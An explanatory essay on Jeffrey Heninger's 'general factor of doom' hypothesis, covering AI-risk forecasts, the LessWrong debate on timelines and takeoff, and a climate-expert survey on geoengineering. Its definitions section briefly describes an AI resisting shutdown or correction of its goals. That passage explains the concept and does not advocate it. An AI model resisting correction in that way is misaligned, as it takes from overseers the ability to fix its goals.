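# Jeffrey Heninger's "Against a General Factor of Doom": do separate AI-risk estimates move together?

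## What Heninger argued

In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Jeffrey Heninger (2022) suspected that people who think about catastrophes answer many separate questions about a danger, such as climate change or artificial intelligence, from one overall level of pessimism. He called this habit a "general factor of doom". He thought that people who work on AI risk might be doing this and that they shouldn't. He also thought a survey could help settle the matter, because answers to questions with no obvious connection should not be correlated across people.

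The post appeared on the AI Impacts website on November 22, 2022, and a day later on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. AI Impacts is a small research project in Berkeley, California, founded in 2014 by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano and housed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It studies the probable effects of human-level AI on the world. Two of its questions, when such AI will arrive and how fast things will move around that point, are also at the top of Heninger's list.

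In a year-end update, Stewart and Grace (2022) named Heninger as one of three new research analysts there and noted that his hiring was still in process. He came from physics, mainly plasma physics, turbulence and chaos theory, and had worked toward fusion power, according to *Jeffrey Heninger*, a staff profile from MATS, the AI safety training program where he is now a senior research manager. His post takes about five minutes to read, and he openly acknowledges how much of it is guesswork.

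### The terms

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to a technology, usually AI, causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. The expression goes back at least to a 2009 comment on LessWrong and became widely known only in 2023, after Heninger wrote. Well-known people have given figures from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). People differ over what counts as doom, the time frame, and whether to assume that someone builds very powerful AI, so their figures are not always comparable.

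Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that then helped fund AI Impacts, defines it as AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at the level of a human professional. Someone's timelines are how long they expect it to be until AGI exists.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In LessWrong's glossary entry *AI Takeoff*, a "soft" or slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a "hard" one is much quicker. Open Philanthropy instead uses "takeoff" for the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. That period ends at AGI, which is about where LessWrong's begins. Heninger asks about what happens after AGI, so he uses the LessWrong sense.

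Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people want from it, and corrigibility is a more modest aim. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. This is hard to arrange because an AI can usually achieve a goal better by continuing to pursue it, so an AI that has only partly learned the wrong goal already has a reason to resist correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases an earlier definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible AI shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't interfere with the button or try to get it pressed, builds only successors that obey the same rules, and otherwise carries out its task.

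### Which comes first, the number or the answers

Heninger started from a survey in which the climate experts who expected severe damage were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) than their less worried colleagues. He would have expected the reverse. He guessed that the experts had not considered the questions separately.

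Psychologists speak of a general factor when one underlying quantity accounts for many separate scores. A familiar example is general intelligence, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Heninger hypothesized that pessimism about AI works similarly. A person first decides how "doomy" the whole subject is, and that level then determines their answer to each specific question. He did not claim to know whether the level comes from thinking about one particular question, from a generally optimistic or pessimistic outlook, or from something else.

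Heninger recommends answering each specific question separately, combining the answers into several plausible futures, and only then working out p(doom) from those futures.

For example, suppose someone's p(doom) depends on just two questions, whether AI will be hard to correct and whether governments will fail to regulate it. They put each at 50% and treat them as independent, so each of the four possible combinations has a 25% chance. They put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if both things go wrong, 20% if only correction is hard, 10% if only regulation fails, and 2% if neither happens. Their p(doom) is the average, 23%. If good news about regulation then lowers their estimate of the chance that it fails from 50% to 20%, their p(doom) falls to about 16%, while their estimate of the chance that AI will be hard to correct stays at 50%.

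Someone who works from an overall level can't do this. The good news either leaves the level unchanged and has no effect, or lowers it and makes AI seem easier to correct as well, for reasons unrelated to AI. Heninger grants that the detailed method takes more work, and says he wouldn't be surprised if few people used it.

How could anyone tell which method people are using? His proposal is to ask them a set of questions that all bear on doom but are "not obviously connected to each other." For climate change he suggests four:

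- how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming
- how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace
- how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040
- how plant growth would change if particles in the stratosphere scattered 2% of incoming sunlight

The first of these depends on atmospheric physics and the third mostly on politics and economics, so an expert who gives a pessimistic estimate for the monsoon has no obvious reason to give one for American emissions. If the answers to all four correlated across people anyway, Heninger would count that as evidence for a general factor.

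### Nine questions about AI

He then wondered whether something similar was going on in AI alignment research, and wrote a parallel list. In short form:

1. How long until someone develops AGI?
2. How hard will the takeoff be?
3. How fragile are good values? (If two ethical systems are similar, are they similarly good?)
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a system of values?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible?
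6. Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
7. How likely is human extinction if nobody solves the alignment problem?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for research that makes AI more capable?
9. How hard is it to put that governance into practice and enforce it?

The doomy answer, the one that makes catastrophe more likely, is easy to identify for most of these questions. It is "very hard" for the fourth, fifth, eighth and ninth, and "no" for the sixth, because small early failures would serve as warnings.

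Heninger had what he called a vague impression that many people's answers to these questions correlate, but he wrote, "I don't have any good evidence for this." A spot check of an existing survey and a graph from Twitter added little evidence, and he hoped somebody would survey AI safety researchers properly.

He also conceded that some pairs of answers ought to go together, but thought people would disagree about which. Christiano, as Heninger reads him, expects short timelines to come with a slow takeoff, but not everyone agrees. Another person might sort the questions under two headings, "AGI is simple" and "Aligning things is hard," and expect answers to agree within each heading but not between them. Timelines would presumably go under the first, and both corrigibility and governance under the second. The expected pattern also depends on how much an AGI will resemble people. If the resemblance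 is close, aligning an AGI and aligning the institutions that govern it could be about equally hard. If it isn't, teaching good values to an AGI could be far harder than teaching them to people, and the answers about AI and governance would diverge.

Heninger concludes from this variety that it would be surprising if answers to all nine questions correlated, and that it would be natural to suspect a general factor if they did. The reasoning seems to be that when some people link two answers one way and others link them the opposite way, the links should roughly cancel across the group. This works if the competing views have similar numbers of followers. If most people in the field share one picture of how AI will develop, their answers could correlate for that reason alone, and Heninger does not say how to rule this out.

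### Related biases

Heninger did not think he had found something entirely new, and he names three related ideas. The oldest is the halo effect (called the horns effect when the first impression is bad), in which one good or bad belief about a person or brand influences every other belief about them. Edward Thorndike, who coined the term, noticed in a 1920 study that raters tended to think of a person as good or inferior in general and to let that feeling influence their ratings of separate qualities. A general factor of doom is very close to this, with people judging the future instead of a person.

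Heninger next discusses mood affiliation, a term from the economist Tyler Cowen. He describes it as responding to an argument according to how it affects the mood around an issue. He thinks the bias he proposes is more specific and feels less emotional, since the people he has in mind can produce detailed arguments for why the future will be maximally or minimally doomy. The difference seems smaller in light of Cowen's own account. *The fallacy of mood affiliation*, published on Marginal Revolution in 2011, describes people who choose a mood first and then find views to match it. Cowen's main example is the debate over economic growth, where the mood is often plain optimism or pessimism and "ought-to-be-independent views" follow from it. Some people, for instance, see that air and water have become cleaner and therefore dismiss well-grounded accounts of particular environmental problems.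 This is roughly Heninger's hypothesis, eleven years earlier and with optimism in place of pessimism, though Heninger adds a way to test for it.

The third related idea is "surprising and suspicious convergence," a phrase from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. In the standard example, Oliver believes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, and Oliver concludes that donating to the opera is best for that too. Options that serve one aim well may also tend to serve another, just as fast runners tend to throw far, but the best option for one aim is seldom the best for the other. Eleanor may therefore suspect that Oliver chose the opera first and then looked for reasons to support it.

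Heninger takes the convergence idea to be mostly about beliefs that stay the same when someone's worldview changes, whereas he is interested in beliefs within a single worldview that correlate more than they should. That reading fits the half of the idea about people who adopt new values and then find new reasons to stay in the same career. It fits Oliver less well, because he has not changed his worldview and uses one commitment to answer two separate questions.

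### 512 futures

Heninger accepts that the futures people describe in their detailed arguments are plausible. But given how much people disagree, he finds it odd that they concentrate on so few futures, and that those few are about equally doomy on so many specific points. In a footnote, he proposes picking 0 (doomy) or 1 (not doomy) at random for each of the nine questions, then trying to write a believable story of AI development that fits the result. For example, it doesn't seem hard to imagine an AGI that comes late, takes off fast and learns human values easily, in a world with well-designed rules that nobody enforces.

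As an illustration, nine yes-or-no questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. If every question split people evenly and the answers were independent, each combination would be equally common. A group of 512 people would then include, on average, one person who was doomy on all nine questions and one who was doomy on none, so 2 in 512 would have uniform answers. Under a perfect single factor, all 512 people would have uniform answers, and nobody would give any of the other 510 combinations.

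Real people would fall somewhere in between. Suppose half the group are pessimists who give the doomy answer to each question 80% of the time, and half are optimists who give it 20% of the time. Each question still splits the group evenly, but any two answers have a correlation of 0.36, and about 69 people in 512 give the doomy answer to every question or to none. Even a fairly loose general factor makes such uniform answers more than thirty times as common.

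The same count can arise without a general factor. If everyone has an 80% chance of giving the doomy answer to each question, independent of their other answers, about 69 people in 512 again have uniform answers, nearly all of them doomy, and the correlation between any two questions is zero. Many people in a field may therefore be gloomy about everything just because each gloomy answer is popular. This is a good reason to look at correlations across people, as Heninger suggests, rather than count pessimists.

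### Why he thinks the habit is a mistake

Heninger argues that people shouldn't reason from a general factor of doom, whether or not a survey shows that they do. His first objection is that it introduces spurious correlations between unrelated answers. His second is that it narrows the range of futures people consider, because they overlook mixed ones that are bad in some respects and manageable in others. He expects the actual future to be mixed, for AI as for climate change or public health, and thinks a single level of doom is too simple to describe it.

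Heninger's example is the COVID-19 pandemic. He was surprised to learn that designing a good vaccine had taken only two days, and that public health agencies were so willing to follow political considerations over probabilistic reasoning. By his own account, he had been too pessimistic about vaccine development and not pessimistic enough about the agencies. Becoming more pessimistic or more optimistic overall would have reduced one of these errors and increased the other. This is one person's recollection of one crisis, so it can't show how common such mixed errors are.

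## Which answers should go together: the debate on LessWrong

By April 2026, Heninger's post had 63 points and 19 comments on LessWrong. About a third of the comments concern climate experts. Most of the others discuss how much answers about AI should agree with each other, a question Heninger had left open. Without an answer to it, nobody can tell whether a correlation is suspicious or expected.

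The user Noosphere89 reviewed the post for LessWrong's 2022 Review, in which users reassess posts from that year. Noosphere89 agreed that people probably rely on a general factor of doom too much, but saw some reason for the answers to correlate and thought a very weak general factor was plausible. Overall, Noosphere89 called it "a reasonably useful post that talks about a small thing pretty competently."

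### Timelines and takeoff speed

The highest-scoring comment came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. He agreed with Heninger "in spirit" but thought that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated." He was a bit surprised that people's views on them weren't already more correlated. Short timelines leave the world less time to prepare, and a fast takeoff leaves it less time to react and correct mistakes, so both should raise p(doom).

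The point about p(doom) barely weakens Heninger's argument. He recommends that people work out p(doom) from their specific answers, so it should rise and fall with each of them even if the answers are unrelated to one another. His test concerns the specific answers. The more serious objection is that two of these answers, on timelines and takeoff speed, may belong together.

Kokotajlo's explanation was that a slower takeoff causes shorter timelines but also tends to go with longer ones. A user named Algon thought he had the first claim backwards. Another user, sanxiyn, replied that the claim was the usual view and that Paul Christiano had argued for it convincingly. Kokotajlo confirmed that he had meant what he wrote.

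The first claim holds the difficulty of building AGI fixed. If takeoff is slow, useful AI that falls well short of AGI arrives long before AGI does. Researchers can use it to work faster, so they reach AGI sooner.

The second claim is about differences in difficulty. If AGI needs relatively little computation to train, developers will reach it early and will also move quickly from useful AI to AGI. If it needs a lot, both steps will probably take longer.

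A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose researchers do one unit of work per year until AI is good enough to help, and two units per year from that point on. Takeoff here means the time from that point until AGI.

| Imagined world | Work needed for AGI | Work left when AI starts helping | Length of takeoff | Time until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is hard, AI helps late | 20 units | 2 units | 1 year | 19 years |
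| AGI is hard, AI helps early | 20 units | 10 units | 5 years | 15 years |
| AGI is easy, AI helps from halfway | 8 units | 4 units | 2 years | 6 years |

When AGI is hard to build, early help from AI makes takeoff last four years longer and makes AGI arrive four years sooner. But if AI always starts helping at the halfway point, making AGI easier to build shortens both takeoff and the time until AGI.

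Christiano made the fixed-difficulty argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff, he wrote, seems to mean that "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner." In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of comments on the essay and a later conversation, Yudkowsky objects to the word "sooner" because the impact comes sooner only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable. People's estimates of that date depend on how they think AI abilities grow, and those who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from today. In terms of the example, Christiano was comparing two worlds in which AGI is equally hard, but people who disagree about takeoff often disagree about the difficulty too.

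Heninger had cited the essay for the view that short timelines and fast takeoff are anti-correlated. When sanxiyn raised this in the comments, Kokotajlo answered that if Christiano thought so, he was wrong. Kokotajlo accepted that a slow takeoff speeds up research, but thought this effect was too weak to outweigh the reasons why short timelines and fast takeoff would go together. He also recalled Christiano saying something similar, that AGI by 2030 would probably mean a very fast takeoff. This rests only on Kokotajlo's memory of private conversations, but it is compatible with the essay's argument.

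Davidson put numbers on both effects in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post summarizing his research for Open Philanthropy. He used Open Philanthropy's definition of takeoff, the time from 20% automation to full automation. With the difficulty of AGI fixed, shortening takeoff by two years in his model delays its end by three years. He then varied the difficulty. His median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, and he gave a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. With a median of 10³¹, 100,000 times lower, the chance rose to about 40%.

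These figures describe the period before AGI, whereas Heninger's question is about what happens after it. A slow takeoff after AGI cannot make AGI arrive sooner. The fixed-difficulty effect is therefore much less relevant to his question than to Davidson's, and it is a weaker reason to expect short timelines and fast takeoff not to go together in Heninger's survey.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes a more recent model that also covers the later period, from the automation of coding to superintelligence. In its simulations, faster takeoffs do tend to accompany shorter timelines. One measure of speed is how long each successive doubling of AI's contribution to research takes if only its judgment about what to research improves. Each doubling takes no more than about 70% as long as the last in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in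 which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in 2027.

This correlation arises partly because some of the model's assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after that point. But the modelers also assumed that if coding ability improved quickly, research judgment probably would too, so the result partly reflects what they already believed.

Kokotajlo had become less certain by then. Three years earlier he had told Heninger that the two answers should be heavily correlated, but now he wrote, "I'm not sure that's correct," and gave a reason for the opposite pattern. If AGI takes a long time, a huge amount of computing power will be available when it arrives, and the first methods that work will probably use it inefficiently. Improving those methods could then produce an extremely fast takeoff.

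*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same group, reports slightly shorter timelines but somewhat slower takeoff. Takeoff slowed because the group corrected its model to allow for the training that developers must do before they can benefit from better software. Only the shorter timelines point toward doom, so someone answering from one overall level of pessimism would have had trouble making both changes. These forecasters therefore seem to be doing at least some of what Heninger recommends, with the help of an explicit model.

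### Across people and within one forecast

The simulations show which events go together within one set of forecasts, while Heninger tests which answers go together across people. These two patterns can differ completely.

Suppose everyone in a group gives a 50% chance to early AGI with a fast takeoff and a 50% chance to late AGI with a slow one. Each person thinks AGI's timing and takeoff speed are tightly linked. But everyone gives the same answers, 50% for early AGI and 50% for a fast takeoff, so a correlation across people can't be calculated.

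Suppose instead that half the group gives early AGI and a fast takeoff an 80% chance each, while the other half gives each a 20% chance. Everyone treats the two questions as independent, so learning that AGI will come early would not change anyone's view of takeoff. The answers would still correlate perfectly across the group.

Kokotajlo's argument about difficulty connects the two cases. If people broadly agree that easy AGI would mean both an early arrival and a fast takeoff, but disagree about how easy AGI is, their answers will correlate across people for a good reason. Without that disagreement, a link between arrival and takeoff in each person's forecast isn't enough to produce the correlation.

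### Korzekwa's four beliefs

Richard Korzekwa, a colleague of Heninger's at AI Impacts, replied to Kokotajlo by asking how many doomy answers one view of AGI could explain. In this view, AGI is an "attractor state" that researchers following current lines of work will fall into by default and with little warning. Someone who believes this has reason to expect short timelines and a fast takeoff, and to think that alignment is hard, that failing at the first attempt would be terrible, and that people will struggle to coordinate in time.

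Most of Heninger's nine questions are about these same matters. If their answers correlate, a shared belief in the attractor state could be the reason. But Korzekwa listed four other doomy beliefs that he didn't think this view explained:

- Warning shots (smaller AI disasters that come before a catastrophe) will not improve anyone's behavior at all.
- Someone, somewhere, will put large resources into building AGI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it.
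- Narrow AI, which can do only particular kinds of task, basically doesn't matter to how things turn out.
- The cost of computing power will keep falling at or near its past rate.

Korzekwa's point is partly about the reasons people give. Someone who believes in the attractor state might say that coordination is hard because AGI appears suddenly and by accident, but the people he has in mind say that the relevant institutions are incapable of coordinating. They also think that almost nothing short of a superintelligence can steer the world, which goes further than saying that narrow AI will have too little time to matter.

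He allowed that a broader belief that anything is hard to align, including institutions and civilizations, could explain some of the second group. He accepted a weak version of this and gave the attractor state substantial credence. Overall, he still found the case for strong correlations "iffy".

Kokotajlo basically agreed. He wrote that, in theory, these four beliefs should correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff, and that a survey measuring the actual correlations would help show how strong the general-factor bias is. Such a survey would be a better test than the nine questions, because the two men had said in advance which correlations would be surprising. But they didn't say how large a "mild" correlation is, so people could still disagree about what a correlation of 0.2 showed.

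The belief about computing costs also seems out of place on the list. Cheaper computing lets developers afford larger training runs, which brings AGI closer in models like Davidson's, so a person who expects costs to keep falling has an ordinary reason to expect short timelines. The belief that warning shots will change nothing is more useful because it depends on how people and governments behave, which has no such direct connection to when AGI arrives.

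### leogao's answers

The user leogao defended correlated answers more broadly. leogao said that most of their own answers correlate because they come from one underlying model of AI, and many of Heninger's questions are different ways of asking about that model. leogao added that separate arguments about each question don't make every combination of answers coherent. This challenges Heninger's exercise of choosing nine answers at random and writing a believable story around them. If most of the 512 combinations are incoherent, it is less odd that people's answers concentrate on a few.

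leogao also argued that a community that is good at finding the truth should converge on most questions and be left with only a few cruxes, meaning disagreements on which the rest depend. Convergence by itself would not produce the correlations Heninger was looking for, because a question that everyone answers the same way can't correlate with anything. The remaining cruxes could. If people still disagree about one basic matter, such as how hard AGI is to build, they will also disagree about every answer that follows from it.

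leogao then answered all nine questions. Six of the answers are doomy: timelines are probably short, takeoff will probably be fast, values are fragile, corrigibility is hard, extinction is more than 90% likely if nobody solves alignment, and good governance is hard to enforce. The other three are not. leogao doesn't expect it to be hard to teach values to an AGI, thinks that simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones (and, on some definitions, already happen), and considers good governance relatively easy to design.

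The three hopeful answers make this look like the kind of mixed picture Heninger wanted to see more of, but leogao qualifies each of them. According to leogao, teaching values is not relevant to why things might go wrong, the early failures won't change people's minds enough, and there is little point in considering the design of governance apart from its enforcement. These qualifications may follow accurately from a detailed model, but someone who had already settled on a gloomy conclusion might also write them to explain away the good news.

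The score doesn't help decide between these readings. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would give exactly six doomy answers 16% of the time, and a pessimist with an 80% chance of giving the doomy answer to each question would do so 18% of the time.

### Bias or a shared cause

A large survey would reveal more than one person's answers, but a correlation in it could still have either explanation. Suppose the nine answers all correlate with one another at 0.3. Statisticians can look for the single score that captures as much as possible of the variance, which is a measure of how much people's answers differ. With equal correlations, this score is just an equally weighted sum of the nine answers (after putting them all on the same scale), and its share of the variance is:

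(1 + 8 × 0.3) / 9 = 3.4 / 9 ≈ 38%

The 1 is an answer's own variance, and 8 × 0.3 is the sum of its correlations with the other eight answers. If the answers were uncorrelated, the share would be 1/9, or 11%.

A score that accounts for 38% of the variance is not necessarily a general factor of doom. Suppose people differ in how easy they think AGI is to build, and each of their nine answers correlates at about 0.55 with that belief. If the answers have nothing else in common, any two of them will correlate at 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3, and the score will again account for 38%. A gloomy temperament with the same correlation to each answer would produce the same figures.

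A survey that separates the two needs questions on which they lead to different predictions. Korzekwa's beliefs are one attempt at such questions. The argument about takeoff suggests another, if the survey also asks how much computation AGI will take to train and defines takeoff as the run-up to AGI. By Christiano's reasoning, among people who give similar answers about computation, those who expect a slower takeoff should expect AGI sooner. If a general factor is at work, the gloomier people among those with similar answers will tend to expect both AGI soon and a fast takeoff.

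This test could miss some of the bias, because pessimism might also influence what people say about training. Comparing only people who agree about training would then remove part of the difference in pessimism that the survey was meant to measure.

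## The climate survey that prompted the post

Heninger took his surprising result from Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts* (2019). The two researchers, from the University of Kassel's economics department, surveyed climate negotiators and scientists who work with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They surveyed 723 people from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's short notice of the study, *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* About 70% were negotiators.

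The survey had three questions on geoengineering. Among people who gave an opinion:

- 45% thought it important or very important to include geoengineering in current climate negotiations.
- 53% wanted, to a moderate or high degree, more investment in research on technologies such as reflecting sunlight.
- 64% would moderately or strongly favor large-scale deployment if a climate catastrophe were approaching and it was too late to avoid it by conventional means.

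Negotiators were keener than scientists on all three. For example, 64% of negotiators wanted more research, against 31% of scientists.

Respondents also rated how climate change would affect living conditions up to 2100, once for the world and once for their home country. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger counted anyone who answered "very negative" as expecting severe damage. By that standard, 49% expected it globally and 30% at home.

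Two more measures tracked confidence in efforts to cut emissions. One averaged respondents' views on how much China, the United States, the European Union and two other groups of countries would reduce emissions without a new international agreement. The other averaged four answers about the pledges countries were making in 2015, such as whether countries would keep them and whether the pledges would limit warming to under 2°C.

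### Damage to the world and damage at home

The result surprised both Heninger and the researchers. Dannenberg writes in *The future of geoengineering*, a blog post about the study, that they had expected people who were worried about damage and disillusioned with emission cuts to be more open to geoengineering. They found the opposite. They then looked at the damage people expected in their own countries and "finally found" the pattern they had expected: experts who expected severe damage at home were more supportive.

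Heninger's post quotes the finding about global damage but not the one about damage to respondents' home countries. The table gives both, in percentage points, from a version of the analysis that counts "I don't know" as not supportive. Each estimate compares respondents who are similar in other ways, including their confidence in emission cuts and their answer about the other kind of damage. The ranges come from running the analysis with and without adjusting for how rich the home country is.

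| Support for | Expects severe global damage | Expects severe home damage | Expects both (approximate sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More research funding | −17 to −18 | +18 to +24 | +1 to +6 |
| Including geoengineering in negotiations | −14 to −16 | +6 to +11 | −8 to −5 |
| Deployment in an emergency | −8 | +9 | +1 |

The effects on research funding are the clearest. Leaving out the "I don't know" answers, as the main analysis does, barely changes them. The effect of home damage on support for negotiations is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for wealth, and both effects on deployment are weak enough to plausibly be due to chance.

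The last column is a simple sum, so it is only a rough guide, but it fits poorly with the idea of a general factor. If overall pessimism made people oppose geoengineering, people gloomy about both the world and their own country should be the most opposed. Instead, they are about as likely to support research as people who expect severe damage in neither place. The strongest opposition comes from people who expect disaster for the world but not for their own country.

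Each additional point of confidence in the 2015 pledges, on a four-point scale, was associated with 13 to 15 points more support for research and 6 to 8 points more for including geoengineering in negotiations, but it made no clear difference to support for deployment. Confidence that countries would cut emissions without a new agreement had no clear effect on views about negotiations, and only small, uncertain positive effects on support for research and deployment. The evidence for the part of Heninger's quotation about mitigation efforts therefore comes mostly from people's confidence in the pledges.

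Dannenberg says the researchers turned to the home-country comparison after their original expectation had failed, which is a reason for some caution. But they also used a projection, independent of anyone's opinion, of how much income per person each country would lose by 2100 if climate change continued unchecked. Each additional ten points of projected loss went with two to three points more support for research. A respondent's mood can't affect an economic projection, so this part of the pattern needs another explanation, the obvious one being that people in threatened countries want more options.

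Fritz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Climate beliefs, climate technologies and transformation pathways*, surveyed more than 22,000 members of the general public in 22 countries. They also found that worry about climate change and expected personal harm both predicted support for technologies that remove carbon dioxide or reflect sunlight. Baum, Brutschin and colleagues (2025), in *A new hope or phantom menace?*, used data from 30 countries and found that both hopeful people and worried people were more supportive of reflecting sunlight, which a single scale from gloom to optimism would not predict.

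Baum and colleagues also describe an earlier Swiss experiment, in which people with more negative feelings about climate change were more favorable to reflecting sunlight only if they had received no information about it. Experts presumably know more than the public, so this could help explain why worry about the world does not make them more supportive, but not why they are less supportive.

### How much room is left for a general factor

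In Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's data, people who are more pessimistic about the world also tend to be more pessimistic about their own country, even among those whose countries face similar projected losses. A general factor would explain this, but so would people reasoning that a disaster for the world is usually bad for their own country. The two kinds of pessimism affect support in opposite directions, so a single factor can't explain the whole pattern.

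General pessimism could still account for part of the result. If two experts both expect severe damage in their own country, but only one expects it for the world, that expert may be more pessimistic in general, and so may also doubt geoengineering more. If two experts agree about the world, but only one expects severe damage at home, that expert may live in a more exposed place, and so have a stronger reason to want geoengineering. General pessimism and self-interest could together produce both effects in the table.

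Another comparison offers little support for a general factor. After accounting for what respondents expected globally, those who were more confident that countries would cut emissions were no more optimistic about their own country. Confident negotiators expected less damage at home, but confident scientists expected more. This comparison isn't decisive, because accounting for global expectations may also remove some general pessimism.

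The negotiators also supply most of the evidence for the result Heninger quoted. Among them, expecting severe global damage lowered support for research by 21 points. Among the IPCC scientists, it lowered support by 10 to 14 points, an effect that is hard to distinguish from chance because that analysis included only 129 scientists. Negotiators represent governments, so their answers may partly reflect national positions.

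Another problem is that support for a policy is a preference, whereas the hypothesis is about forecasts. The two can differ widely, as they did in the New Scientist survey that Dinneen and Cuff (2025) reported in *Climate scientists expect attempts to dim the sun by 2100*. According to SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century*, 66% of the 120 IPCC contributors who responded expected a large-scale attempt to dim the sun, while 64% rejected considering it if the world were certain to pass 2°C of warming. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% expected an attempt but rejected considering one under that condition.

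It is unclear whether opposing geoengineering is the doomy answer. It is doomy if geoengineering would reduce climate damage, but someone who thinks geoengineering would cause a new disaster opposes it to make catastrophe less likely.

### What the commenters proposed

The user Ape in the coat thought Heninger's result reflected attachment to a preferred solution more than a general factor. In this user's view, experts who consider current efforts insufficient usually have a policy in mind, treat the expected damage as a reason to adopt it, and see geoengineering as a competing solution.

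sanxiyn objected that no single policy could solve climate change. Even closing every coal power station in the world by magic would remove at best 20% of emissions, so such a policy would complement geoengineering. Ape in the coat replied that the preferred solution could be a whole set of policies. The better geoengineering works, the less important it is to cut emissions, so someone who thinks cutting emissions is very important will naturally think geoengineering isn't very effective.

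This reply answers sanxiyn's point about single policies, but its last step can go wrong. Evidence that geoengineering works badly is a good reason to think emission cuts are important, but concluding that geoengineering must work badly because you have already decided emission cuts are important is closer to the motivated reasoning Heninger was worried about.

Some evidence suggests that experts see geoengineering and emission cuts as competitors. In the New Scientist survey, 68% named weaker support for emission cuts as one of the most serious risks of geoengineering. But in Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's data, people who attached more importance to other negotiation topics, including emission targets, were much more likely to want geoengineering discussed too. Some of them may just rate everything as important, but if they saw the solutions simply as rivals, we would expect the opposite.

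Ape in the coat saw a parallel in AI safety, where people who hope that researchers will solve technical alignment are pessimistic about alternatives such as regulation. If that is right, it would weaken any general factor, because people who favor technical research would give optimistic answers about alignment and pessimistic ones about governance, while people who favor regulation would do the opposite.

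Lao Mein made a useful distinction between doubting that geoengineering will work and opposing it, and pointed out that the survey measured opposition. Lao Mein suspected that climate scientists oppose geoengineering more when they find it more plausible, because a workable remedy would weaken their case against capitalism and industry. The survey had no question about whether geoengineering would work, so it can't test this, and Lao Mein labeled the comment "~30% sophistry." Other evidence counts against the stronger claim that these scientists want to block research. For *Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering* (2026), Kravitz, Yoder and colleagues interviewed 63 climate experts in the United States and India in 2021. Only 3% supported deploying solar geoengineering and 35% opposed it, but most said it needed more research.

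Lao Mein also rejected the parallel with AI. Some safety researchers may think that work on aligning AI built with current methods is ineffective, but they don't try to stop it, and neither do people who want to slow AI development. This doesn't really contradict Ape in the coat's claim that people are pessimistic about rival approaches, because people can be pessimistic about an approach without sabotaging it.

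Dagon suggested a moral, almost religious, explanation: people caused climate change through greed and shortsightedness, so trying to escape it through ingenuity is only more hubris. The public surveys give this some indirect support. Baum and colleagues found that people who felt more afraid, angry, sad or worried about climate change were also more averse to tampering with nature. But worried members of the public still tended to support geoengineering, so this aversion could explain the experts' answers only if experts felt it more strongly.

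Patrice Ayme thought the experts were being realistic, since anyone who looks honestly at rising emissions will expect severe damage and see that nobody could deploy a plausible form of geoengineering in the next few decades. Ayme was the only commenter to mention the home-country finding, and attributed it to desperation when the danger becomes personal. The feasibility claim is the weak point of this argument. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger cite estimates that spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cost tens of billions of dollars a year and could return temperatures to pre-industrial levels within one or two decades. They also list serious risks, including ozone loss, changes in rainfall and the shock of stopping suddenly, so a realist could still oppose it as unsafe.

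Drawing on personal reading, Noah Scales suggested that pessimistic climate scientists might share doubts about whether countries will keep their climate commitments, whether the politics of geoengineering will stay friendly, and whether climate models are detailed enough to guide it. Distrust of governments would then give people a reason both to expect severe damage and to fear that governments would handle geoengineering badly. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger tested a related idea, that people judge geoengineering differently from a global and a national perspective because global governance is harder. If so, the difference between the two perspectives should have been greater in well-governed countries, but they found no clear pattern.

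### A cleaner test

Heninger's four climate questions, on the Asian monsoon, people displaced by rising seas, American emissions and plant growth, would avoid several of these problems. All four ask for estimates, and three fix the size of the physical change, such as the rise in sea level. Expecting rapid warming is therefore no reason for an expert to give a high number for displaced people. A belief that nature is fragile could still connect the answers on the monsoon and plant growth, so correlations with the answer on American emissions would be the most suspicious.

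Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, came fairly close to such a test. They were collecting forecasts from 211 IPCC authors when Heninger's post appeared. The median forecast was 2.7°C of peak warming by 2100, but the median date for net zero carbon dioxide emissions was 2075, which fits scenarios that keep warming below 2°C. The respondents were thus gloomier about temperature than about emissions. Wynes and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people answer more optimistically when a question is about something good.

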